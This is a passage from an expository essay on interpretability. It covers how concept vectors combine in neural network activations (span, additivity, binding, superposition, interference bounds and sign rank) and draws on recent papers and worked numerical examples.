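Pitt argues that a word's meaning can have parts without having a complete definition. The meaning of "blue" can contain "coloured" even if nothing else can be added to "coloured" to make "blue". If word meanings had no parts, he argues, the redundancy of "male father" and the fact that fathers are male would have no explanation. This is a good reason to think that some meanings have parts, but Pitt gives up on complete definitions for words like "blue". A list of basic concepts that yields only "coloured"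 does not express the full meaning of "blue".

Research on children offers some further support for the idea that word meanings are made of parts. Stringer (2012) tested children as young as two years and ten months and found that their early accuracy with syntax depended on components of word meaning. He concluded that children learn the concepts behind words piece by piece.

Prime theorists agree that "cause to die" is a bad definition of "kill", but they blame this on the search for a short phrase built from words that are themselves complex. A longer paraphrase in primes can specify how directly the act leads to the death, and one for "paint" can mention what the person wants to do, which excludes the exploding vat. Such paraphrases answer the particular counterexamples, but to answer the general claim, prime theorists would need paraphrases that other people could reliably match to the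 right words, including words as close in meaning as "crow" and "raven".

Prototype theorists, following Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, accept that most words have no definition but still use features to describe meanings. They hold that something counts as a bird if it shares enough features with typical birds, and that no single feature is essential. Unlike a strict definition, this explains why people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. However, few actual birds have exactly the features of a typical bird, and combining two concepts does not simply combine their typical features. For example, a goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

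## What sums of concept vectors can and cannot express

Any theory that builds meanings from basic concepts needs a rule for combining them. Concept-vector encodings multiply each vector by a number and add the results. This rule is simple enough that we can calculate what a given set of vectors can express.

### Span and projection

The *span* of a set of vectors is everything this rule can produce from them. In the earlier example, "black wings" was (1, 0, 1) and "hooked beak" was (0, 2, 0). Every sum of the two has equal first and third entries, so their span is a plane inside three-dimensional space. In general, k vectors span at most k dimensions.

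Most activations lie outside the span. The best approximation an encoding can give of such an activation is its *projection*, the nearest point in the span. If the concept vectors are perpendicular, we find the amount of each by dividing its dot product with the activation by its dot product with itself. For the activation (3, 1, 1), this gives 4/2 = 2 for black wings and 2/4 = 0.5 for hooked beak. The projection is (2, 1, 2), which leaves a remainder of (1, 0, −1).

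If the concept vectors overlap, separate dot products count the overlap more than once, which is a form of interference, so we have to solve for all the amounts together. Let V be a table whose columns are the k concept vectors, none of them a sum of the others, and let Vᵀ be the same table with rows and columns swapped. The projection of an activation h is

p = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh,

and the share of h that the concept vectors capture is the squared length of p divided by the squared length of h. In the example this is 9/11, or about 82%.

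The other 18% can still matter a great deal. Suppose the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with (10, 0, −10). The activation gives 30 − 10 = 20, but the projection gives 20 − 20 = 0, so the result comes entirely from the part that the two concepts miss.

### What random directions capture

Suppose a target points in a random direction in d-dimensional space, and we try to build it from k concept vectors chosen without regard to it. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first k lie in the span of the concept vectors. Projecting the target onto this span keeps its first k entries and replaces the others with zeros. If the target has length 1, the squares of its d entries add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square is 1/d on average, and the k vectors capture an average of k/d of the target's squared length.

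In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a weighted sum of 50 concept vectors captures on average 50/4,096, or about 1.2%, of a random target's squared length. This share varies little between targets, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points. Capturing half would take 2,048 vectors. These figures already use the best weights, found by projecting the target onto the span of the concept vectors. Picking a different 50 vectors for each target from a much larger dictionary increases the share, but the reader then has to know which 50 were picked, so the choice becomes part of the code.

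Real activations are usually easier to capture because they vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 dimensions hold 80% of the squared length of a typical activation, spread evenly among them. Fifty vectors in random directions within those 100 dimensions would capture half of that 80%, or 40% of the total.

Researchers often compute concept vectors by averaging activations, and these vectors tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. They would therefore capture far more than 1.2% even if the labels were shuffled. To find out what the concepts themselves contribute, we should compare the concept vectors with 50 vectors computed the same way from random groups of examples.

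The remainder may contain concepts missing from the list, such as whether the photograph was taken at dusk. It may also contain corrections to listed concepts that a single direction represents only roughly, or effects that appear only when two concepts occur together. Some of it may be noise that the network never uses. We can't tell from the size of the remainder which of these it contains.

### Many combinations from few dimensions

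A few vectors capture little of a random target, but they can produce a very large number of combinations if the targets are themselves sums. Suppose every object has k attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and each attribute has n possible values, giving n^k combinations. An *additive* encoding gives each value its own vector and represents an object by the sum of the vectors for its k values.

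Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, show that such an encoding never needs more than 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. If we start from the vector for one combination, such as a small red square, changing red to blue adds the difference between the blue and red vectors, which is the same for every shape and size. Each of the k attributes has n − 1 such differences from its starting value. Every combination's vector is the starting vector plus at most one difference per attribute, so these 1 + k(n − 1) vectors span them all.

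With three attributes of four values each, there are 4^3 = 64 combinations and 12 value vectors, which span at most 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 dimensions. The saving grows quickly:

| Attributes | Values of each | Combinations | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 46 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 91 |

If the attributes have different numbers of values, we find the maximum number of dimensions by subtracting one from each attribute's number of values, adding up the results, and adding one. The 312 attributes in CUB fall into 28 groups, so if every bird had exactly one option from each group, the sums would span at most 1 + 312 − 28 = 285 dimensions.

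Additivity also lets us predict combinations that nobody has observed. In the example with 64 combinations, ten activations are enough: one for the starting combination and one for each of the nine single changes. We can calculate the other 54 by adding differences. For instance, for objects of the same size,

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

Merely naming the right value of each attribute takes even fewer dimensions. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need at least k dimensions for k attributes, and that k is enough however many values each attribute has. With fewer than k dimensions, k flat boundaries can't separate all the combinations of values. Three lines, for example, cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes/no attributes have eight combinations. With k dimensions, each attribute can have its own axis. If an attribute has four values,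 they can be placed at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on that axis. For an object at position x, the score 2jx − j² is then highest for the correct value j. At x = 3, the scores for the four values are 5, 8, 9 and 8.

This compact arrangement makes other questions harder. If red, green, blue and yellow sit at 1, 2, 3 and 4, no single threshold can pick out the objects that are red or blue, because green lies between them. The ten-dimensional encoding supports any grouping of colours. Ten dimensions are the minimum if each value's classifier must give one fixed score when the value is present and another when it is absent. The only exception is when the scores for an attribute's values add up to zero, in which case nine are enough.

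### Additive structure in real vision models

Uselis and colleagues also argue that a model that generalises perfectly to new combinations of attributes must be additive. They assume yes/no attributes and linear classifiers trained in the standard way on some of the combinations. The classifiers must get every remaining combination right and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. Under these conditions, the activations must be sums of one vector per attribute, and the difference vectors for separate attributes must be perpendicular. The proof relies heavily on the requirement of identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation, so the theorem does not establish how closely real models fit this description.

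They measured this for three families of vision models, including CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without captions. The images varied systematically in attributes such as shape, position, size and colour. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations of all the images with that value to get a value vector. They then compared each image's activation with the sum of its value vectors. The score is 1 if the sums match the activations exactly and 0 if they do no better than the overall average activation.

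The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and beat a random baseline, which scored between 0.12 and 0.42, on each set of images. The baseline's scores suggest that some of the apparent additivity would arise anyway. Before scoring, Uselis and colleagues discarded the part of each activation outside the span of the classifiers' weights. Sums therefore explain only about half of the variation even in the part that linear classifiers use to recognise these attributes.

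Directions for different attributes were close to perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with more additive activations were also better at recognising attributes in combinations they had not been trained on. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation across models. A model that is better overall might do well on both measures.

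Even if a model's activations are roughly additive, a method for finding concept vectors may not return vectors that add correctly. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, to CLIP's activations for the CUB photographs. One of the resulting vectors matched white birds and another matched small birds, but the images closest to their sum were not of small white birds.

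To measure the problem, Stein and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether an image shows a given combination of concepts from its scores for the single concepts. On a subset of CUB labelled by colour and size, vectors computed from the labels scored 0.808 out of 1, those from principal component analysis 0.663, and random ones 0.445. Their own method, which forces the vectors for separate attributes to be perpendicular, got a perfect score on simple coloured shapes but only 0.648 on the birds. These scores don't test addition alone, because a linear model can calculate "small and white" from accurate scores for "small" and "white". A low result may only mean that the scores for the single concepts are inaccurate.

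### Which property belongs to which object

The examples so far have had one object each. With two objects, addition loses track of which property belongs to which. The sum for "a red square and a blue circle" is

red + square + blue + circle,

and the sum for "a blue square and a red circle" has the same four terms. No reader can tell the two scenes apart, however powerful it is, because the vectors are identical. The equation that predicted the blue circle causes this problem. If we move "red square" to the other side, it states that a red square plus a blue circle equals a blue square plus a red circle. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a single list of attribute values doesn't capture how attributes attach to objects.

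One solution is to give "red square" a vector of its own. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a systematic way to do this, called *tensor product binding*. It multiplies every entry of the colour vector by every entry of the shape vector and arranges the products in a table. The table for a scene is the sum of the tables for its objects. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), the red square and blue circle give

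| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

The blue square and red circle would instead put the 1s in the other two cells. To find the colour of the square, we take the dot product of each row with the square vector (1, 0). The first row gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for red. This method is exact whenever the shape vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If they are not perpendicular, some of the circle's colour gets mixed into the answer.

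The drawback of binding is the size of the table. A colour vector and a shape vector with 100 entries each give 10,000 products, and binding a third vector of the same length gives a million. In the earlier example of three attributes with four values each, binding all three takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 dimensions, one per combination, while addition takes only 10. Some methods compress the products back to the length of the original vectors, but the answers are then only approximate.

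A network can also avoid the problem by representing objects in separate activations. Language models compute an activation for each word or word fragment, so "red" and "square" can add up in one activation and "blue" and "circle" in another. An explanation then has to report each activation's code separately. A single list of concepts for the whole sentence would lose the pairing, even though the network represents it.

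### Pet fish

Binding records which concepts go together, but combining concepts can also bring in features that none of them has. For example, the typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is orange. Suppose we describe each concept by four features, with invented values:

| | Furry | Lives indoors | Has scales | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
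| Typical pet fish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The closest we can get to the typical pet fish is half of "pet" plus all of "fish", which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This captures 50% of the target and describes a half-furry fish that lives indoors half the time. Adding more of "pet" would make the fish live indoors more, but also make it furrier. The fish isn't orange, and no combination of the two vectors could make it orange, because both have zero for that feature.

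Adding "orange" to the basis concepts would fix the colour, but the encoded fish would still be half-furry and live indoors half the time. The amount of orange also does not follow from the codes for "pet" and "fish", so it has to come from somebody who knows which fish people keep as pets, or from a network that has learned this. We could store "pet fish" as a separate vector, but 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and even if few of them need one, we cannot tell which from the sums.

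How serious this is depends on what we use the encoding for. To decide whether something is a pet fish, we only need to check that it is a pet and that it is a fish, and a threshold rule can do this from accurate scores for the two concepts. The sum fails when we use it to describe a typical pet fish.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Being able to read concepts off an activation doesn't mean the activation is a sum of their vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first property *linear accessibility* and the second *linear representation*.

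An example from Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, shows how much the two can differ. In it, a language model has features for 1,000 animals, all of which lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. The 50 dimensions stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's vector is a mixture of them. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants by taking the dot product of the activation with the elephant vector. Another part uses the furriness vector to work out whether an animal of any species might trigger allergies.

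A version with two attributes shows what goes wrong. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and elephant (0.8, −0.6). When the model processes the word "elephant", the activation is (0.8, −0.6), and the dot products are:

- with elephant, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1
- with size, 0.8
- with furriness, −0.6

All three values are correct. We can rebuild the activation as 1 × elephant, or as 0.8 × size − 0.6 × furriness. If we put all three vectors in one dictionary and sum them using these values, we get (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the activation.

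The same thing happens with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes. The animals in their correct amounts add up to the activation, and so do the attributes. Halving all the amounts gives the right total, but the dictionary then lists the elephant at 0.5 where the model uses 1. A better procedure for finding the amounts can't fix this, because the correct amounts of animals and attributes together add up to twice the activation. The animal amounts are only approximate in the full example, since 1,000 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions, but this is a separate issue.

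The choice of dictionary affects how complicated an explanation of the model looks. With the animal dictionary, the part that looks up elephant facts has one simple connection, while the part that uses furriness is connected to all 1,000 animals. With the attribute dictionary, the part that uses furriness is simple, but the elephant lookup has 50 connections. The halved dictionary is the worst, because both parts get connections to both sets of features. Bushnaq suspects that such arrangements are common in language models, since there is little reason for different parts of a model to use the same set of features, but he gives no measurements.

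### Does the model have a concept of an elephant?

Several people who commented on the example accepted the arithmetic but objected that such a model represents an elephant only through its attributes. A rabbit that was as large, grey and hairless as an elephant, and matched it on the other 47 attributes, would have the same activation. On this view, the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a name for one mixture of them. A good dictionary should therefore contain the attributes, just as it should contain "red" and "triangle" instead of "red triangle".

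Bushnaq agrees that the model can't represent an elephant without also representing its attributes, but maintains that the elephant direction is special because part of the model uses that direction in particular. Someone who described the model only in terms of attributes would see 50 connections and might never notice that together they pick out elephants. Describing a model by its individual neurons is likewise complete but hard to understand. He also says the model can approximately represent a tiny elephant by adding some of the "tiny" vector to the elephant vector.

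He also argues that the example still works if the animals are more than their attributes. We could use 100 dimensions, 50 for the attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random vector that works as a label. This answers the objection about the rabbit but weakens the example, because a dictionary made of the 1,000 label vectors and the 50 attribute vectors would rebuild every activation using the correct animal and attribute values. The point about complexity still holds. If the elephant lookup uses the full elephant vector, label and attributes together, it will still connect to up to 51 entries in this dictionary.

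The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a concept. The commenters are right about the original example if the model must be able to vary "elephant" independently of the attributes, but Bushnaq is right if some part of the model only has to use the elephant value. For a real model, it is useful to ask whether it has labels for animals in addition to their attributes, and which directions its later layers use.

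We can't answer the second question by studying the activations of one layer, even if a dictionary fits them well. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may differ from the features the model computes with. Apollo Research adds in the discussion that the dictionary needing the fewest active entries might contain "red" and "square" even though the model uses "red square". One commenter replied that this hardly matters to a person trying to understand the model, who can combine the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red". This works if the dictionary's entries are understandable and complete, but with 1,000 animals the person would have to combine a lot of effects.

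As a first test of whether the model has a label for elephants, we can find vectors for as many attributes as possible, project its elephant activations onto their span and look at the remainder. If only noise is left, the model resembles Bushnaq's original example. Anything more might be a label or an attribute we forgot. To find out which, we can replace the elephant's remainder with a rabbit's, keep the attributes fixed and ask the model about elephants, for example about their trunks or where they live. If it answers about rabbits instead, the remainder works as a label.

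To find out which directions the model uses, we can change an activation along the elephant vector and along single attribute vectors, and measure the effect on each later part of the model. If a part uses only the elephant value, a change in size should affect it only by changing the dot product with the elephant vector. In the two-attribute version, raising size by 0.1 should have the same effect on that part as raising the elephant value by 0.08. Changing the activation along (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the elephant vector, should have no effect on it, even though both size and furriness change.

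## How overlap between directions limits what can be read out

The 1,000 animal vectors could not all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions. When two vectors overlap, a dot product meant to read out one concept also picks up some of the other, an error called interference. Any network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions has some interference, and the amount depends on the number of dimensions and how many concepts are active at once.

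### How many directions fit

A space of d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more if we allow small overlaps. We measure the overlap between two vectors of length 1 by the absolute value of their dot product, and let μ be the largest overlap we allow. Garg and colleagues use a standard construction that sets each entry of each vector to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs. These mostly cancel, and the chance that the average is further than μ from zero is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).

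With n vectors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is below n²e^(−dμ²/2). If this number is 1 or less, some set of coin flips must succeed. We can therefore always fit at least

n = e^(dμ²/4)

directions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 implies the same kind of growth. It shows that one can map any n points into a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/μ² while changing the distances between them only slightly.

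| Dimensions | Overlap up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 | 167 | 100,000 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 28,000 | 10^10 |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10^17 | 10^40 |

Doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions, and halving the permitted overlap reduces it as much as losing three quarters of the dimensions. Three entries in the table are smaller than d, so perpendicular vectors would give more directions in those cases. Saying that a space holds exponentially many concepts therefore means little without stating the permitted overlap. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, but Garg and colleagues cite a theorem by Noga Alon showing that no arrangement can do much better.

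### The noise from other active concepts

Suppose k concepts are active, each in the amount 1, and all concept vectors point in random directions. The dot product of the activation with the vector for "striped" is the amount of "striped" plus an error, which is the sum of its overlaps with every other active concept. Each overlap is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the error grows only with the square root of k and has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

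With 20 active concepts in 512 dimensions, the typical error in a reading is √(20/512), or about 0.2, compared with a true value of 1 for an active concept. If we count a concept as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, each inactive concept has a 0.57% chance of passing. With 10,000 concepts, about 57 inactive ones would pass, along with nearly all of the 20 active ones, so about three quarters of the resulting list would be wrong.

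Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves how many dimensions are enough to avoid this. For random directions, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ),

leaving aside noise from other sources. With 20 active concepts out of 10,000, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 2,300 dimensions. Vompa also ran simulations with 40,000 trials per setting. Estimates that treat the errors as normally distributed, as the 0.57% above does, came closer to the observed failure rates as failures became rarer.

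Vompa's guarantee applies to a set of active concepts chosen without regard to the directions. Garg and colleagues require one set of directions that works for every combination of k concepts. In the worst combination, all the overlaps have the same sign, so they add up to as much as kμ instead of partly cancelling. Keeping the error below ε then requires μ below ε/k, and the packing formula gives a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n. Garg and colleagues prove that methods that read each concept with one dot product cannot manage with far fewer dimensions, even if they apply a threshold. In the example with 10,000 concepts, this construction would take about 59,000 dimensions, while giving each concept its own dimension would take only 10,000. The worst-case bound is informative only when the total number of concepts is vastly larger than the number active at once.

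### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Reading each concept separately ignores that its dot product with the activation may come from overlap with another concept. Suppose "red" is (1, 0), "round" is (0, 1) and "metal" is (0.8, 0.6). Something that is only red has the activation (1, 0), whose dot products are 1 with red, 0 with round and 0.8 with metal. *Matching pursuit* picks the concept with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what is left. Here it picks red, which leaves nothing, so it correctly excludes metal.

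Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s, shows when such readers can succeed. Its standard reader picks, from all the codes that reproduce the activation, the one whose amounts have the smallest total absolute value. With suitable concept vectors, this exactly recovers every code with at most k active concepts if d is at least a constant times k log(n/k). The logarithm arises because the reader must identify which concepts are active. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 concepts are active, for example, takes about 205 bits.

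| Reader | Has to work for | Dimensions grow roughly like |
|---|---|---|
| One dot product per concept | A typical combination | k log n |
| One dot product per concept | Every combination | k² log n |
| Joint search over all concepts | Every combination | k log(n/k) |

If too many concepts are active, no reader can determine which ones they are from the activation. For example, something red and round has the activation (1, 1), but so does something that is metal in the amount 1.25 and round in the amount 0.25. Both codes produce the same activation and use two concepts, so the reader has no basis for choosing the correct one.

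These bounds concern how accurately a reader can recover amounts. Whether dot products can produce a given set of yes/no groupings is a separate question that depends on sign rank.

A network may also read concepts better than the tools researchers use on it. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder reads each concept with one dot product and a simple cutoff. Vompa points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can implement step-by-step methods similar to matching pursuit. They could therefore, in principle, use concepts packed too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read, though the argument does not establish that trained models do this.

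### Superposition in toy models

Whether training leads networks to store concepts this way is an empirical question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. Each input is a list of feature values. Every value is zero with a fixed probability, called the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild it as

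x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the concept vectors, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error, giving more weight to features designated as important.

Elhage and colleagues trained one such network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

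Storing two features in one dimension, as 1 and −1, shows why sparsity matters. If only the first is active, the second gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. The method fails when both are active. For example, values of 0.7 and 0.5 are stored as h = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which the network reads as 0.2 and 0. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, both are active on only 1% of inputs, whereas a network that dropped one feature would miss it on the 10% of inputs where it is active. If both are always active, the network can recover only their difference.

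In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so an active feature produces false readings for its neighbours that the ReLU alone does not remove. The network learns a negative bias b that pushes these readings below zero, and lengthens the vectors to compensate for the bias also lowering the correct reading. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

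Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks. Later work has mostly supported their account of the toy models themselves. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that networks store most features either almost fully or hardly at all, and tend to store the more frequent ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a transition from storing some features to storing all of them as the number of dimensions grows. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the geometry, in which features interfere only if they share a subspace. The main revision concerns features that tend to occur together, which the original experiments covered only in simple cases.

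### Computing with overlapping concepts

A network also has to compute new concepts from the ones it stores. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that has to detect every pair of active features. For two yes/no features, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron per pair would therefore be enough, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

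Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two of them are active. To check whether "red" and "square" are both active, we average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons may respond to other pairs, but if few features are active, most do not, and the average stays close to the right answer. For n features, the number of neurons needed grows no faster than about n^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the input features are themselves in superposition.

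Those factors can be large. The proof for inputs that are not in superposition uses a width proportional to (log n)^8. For 1,000 features, (log n)^8 is about 5 million, ten times the number of feature pairs. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe growth at large sizes, so we can't learn much from them about how many neurons a network of a particular size would need.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to limit how many pairs a network can compute. Suppose we want to be able to make a network compute any list of p pairs by changing its weights. Different lists require different weights, and specifying a list takes about p log p bits. A network with a few layers of d neurons has a number of weights proportional to d², so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, p can be at most about d²/log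 d. The bound also holds, up to a constant, for networks that sometimes make mistakes.

For 4,096 neurons, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million, although the constant factor could change this considerably. The same number of dimensions can hold 6 × 10^17 directions with overlaps up to 0.2, so a layer can have room for far more concepts than a network of that width could compute. Hänni and colleagues can exceed the limit because their layer always computes the same pairs (all of them), and they don't count the weights that read off each answer.

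Interference also accumulates from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct the errors, and show that a deep network of width d can then imitate a circuit of yes/no operations about d^1.5 wide. They also prove that a linearly readable concept can still be of little use for further computation. If two concepts are each only barely separable by a linear boundary, a linear readout may be unable to detect when both are present, even after another layer.

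### Lack of room and real correlation

The overlap that comes from having too few dimensions can also be useful. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" share a single dimension, and each has the vector 0.71. If a text contains both words, the activation is 1.41, and each word gets the correct reading of 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, half of which comes from the other word. If the text contains only "Christmas", as one about Christmas in July might, both words get a reading of 0.5, although the correct readings are 1 and 0. The shared dimension therefore works well as long as the two words usually appear together.

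In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of sharing when they trained the toy network on real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions, and each input recorded which of them appeared in a passage. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames alone, but it recovered more than half of their variance in context. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

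In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room, side by side if there wasn't, and merged into one if space was very tight. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their overlap does no harm. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) accordingly weights the overlap between two concepts by how often and how strongly they are active together.

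Retraining a network is one way to tell whether directions overlap only because of lack of room or because the inputs are correlated. Overlap due only to lack of room falls on different pairs of directions each time, while overlap due to correlation tends to fall on the same pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares models within groups of ten, where each model has 30 class vectors in 10 dimensions. The pattern of overlaps in one model had an average correlation of 0.17 with the pattern in another when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.88 when correlations ran through all the inputs.

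Adding dimensions is a less reliable test. Prieto and colleagues found that the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular once the network had enough dimensions, even though the months were as correlated in the text as before. In these networks, having too few dimensions forces some concepts to overlap, and correlation influences which ones do.

Overlap can also reflect a quantity that the network needs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of American cities, using data in which every pair of cities appeared together equally often. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, which a linear reader could recover almost perfectly for cities it had not been fitted to. Nearby cities have similar coordinates, so the parts of their vectors that encode location are similar too, and making the vectors perpendicular would remove that information.

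### Perpendicular vectors and edits

Some methods force concept vectors to be perpendicular so that their readings do not interfere. Suppose "December" is (1, 0) and "Christmas" is (0.6, 0.8). We can make them perpendicular by subtracting from "Christmas" the part that points along "December", which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling the result to (0, 1). An activation containing only "Christmas" is still (0.6, 0.8), but its code is now 0.6 of "December" and 0.8 of "Christmas".

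The two new vectors together still capture the whole activation, but the one labelled "Christmas" no longer contains what Christmas shares with December. Removing "December" from this activation removes 36% of its squared length, all of which came from "Christmas". The low score of Stein and colleagues' perpendicular vectors on birds is consistent with such a loss, but it could have other causes.

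We can avoid interference between these two concepts without changing their vectors if we read each concept with a different vector from the one that represents it, a distinction Garg and colleagues make. If we read "Christmas" with (0, 1.25) and "December" with (1, −0.75), each reading is 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other. Both reading vectors have length 1.25, so they amplify any other noise by a quarter, and the amplification grows as the concept vectors get closer together. With more concepts than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can remove all the interference.

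Overlap also affects edits. Adding an amount *a* of concept *j* to an activation changes the reading of concept *i* by *a* times the dot product of *i*'s reading vector and *j*'s concept vector. When 10,000 concepts have random directions in 512 dimensions, adding 1 unit of one concept typically shifts the readings of the others by about 0.044 in either direction. Adding 10 units, to make sure the edit has an effect, shifts them by about 0.44. Even without other noise, this would push about 13% of the inactive concepts over a threshold of 0.5.

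An attacker can exploit the same overlaps by making small changes to many features that all interfere with one important feature. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks.

When the overlap reflects real correlation, the side effect may be what the editor wants. Adding "December" to a description of an ordinary winter evening should perhaps make "Christmas" more likely, but that is a mistake if the editor only wants to change the date. The size of the effect depends on how the later layers read the concepts. Adding one unit of "December" raises the "Christmas" reading by 0.6 if they read "Christmas" with (0.6, 0.8), and leaves it unchanged if they read it with (0, 1.25). Making the researcher's own concept vectors perpendicular changes neither result, because the network still uses its own reading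 vectors.

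## Groupings that a fixed number of dimensions cannot produce

Many uses of an encoding don't need exact readings. To find the photographs of striped things, we only need all of them to score higher on "striped" than the other photographs. Search engines built on text embeddings rely on the same condition, because they turn the query and every document into vectors and return the documents whose dot products with the query are largest. If we treat a concept as a query and its members as the documents it should return, results about search also apply to concept encodings.

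### Sign rank

Suppose four concepts each apply to one of four birds:

| | Crow | Swan | Sparrow | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | + | − | − | − |
| White | − | + | − | − |
| Brown | − | − | + | − |
| Red | − | − | − | + |

With one dimension, every bird and every concept is a single number, so a concept can only rank the birds in increasing or decreasing order of their numbers, and the two birds in the middle never come first. With two dimensions, we can put the birds at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and give each concept the same vector as its bird. Each concept then scores 1 with its own bird and 0 or −1 with the others, so a threshold of 0.5 separates its bird from the rest.

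The *sign rank* of a table is the smallest number of dimensions in which the signs of the dot products reproduce it, with a threshold of zero. This table has sign rank 3. In two dimensions, each concept corresponds to a line through the origin that must separate one bird from the other three. Any three birds therefore lie on one side of some line through the origin, and in a plane this implies that all four lie on one side of a single such line. Some bird's direction is then between those of two others, so its vector is a sum of positive multiples of theirs. It scores below zero whenever they both do, so no concept can pick it out.

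We can fix this by adding a third dimension, with an entry of 1 for every bird and −0.5 for every concept. This subtracts the threshold of 0.5 from every score. The same step works for any table, even if the concepts need different thresholds. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) uses it to prove that the number of dimensions needed to rank every concept's members first is either the sign rank or one less.

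Some tables have a very high sign rank. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) shows that producing every possible grouping of N items by sign takes at least N dimensions, so the 200 bird species would need at least 200. The paper also notes that computing the sign rank of a given table is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large table, so in practice researchers have to rely on bounds.

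### Any k items from 2k + 1 dimensions

Concepts that each apply to only a few items need far fewer dimensions. A construction that Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl published in 1985 can pick out any k items from a collection of any size. It places the items on a line in any order and represents the item at position t by the vector

(1, t, t², …, t^(2k)).

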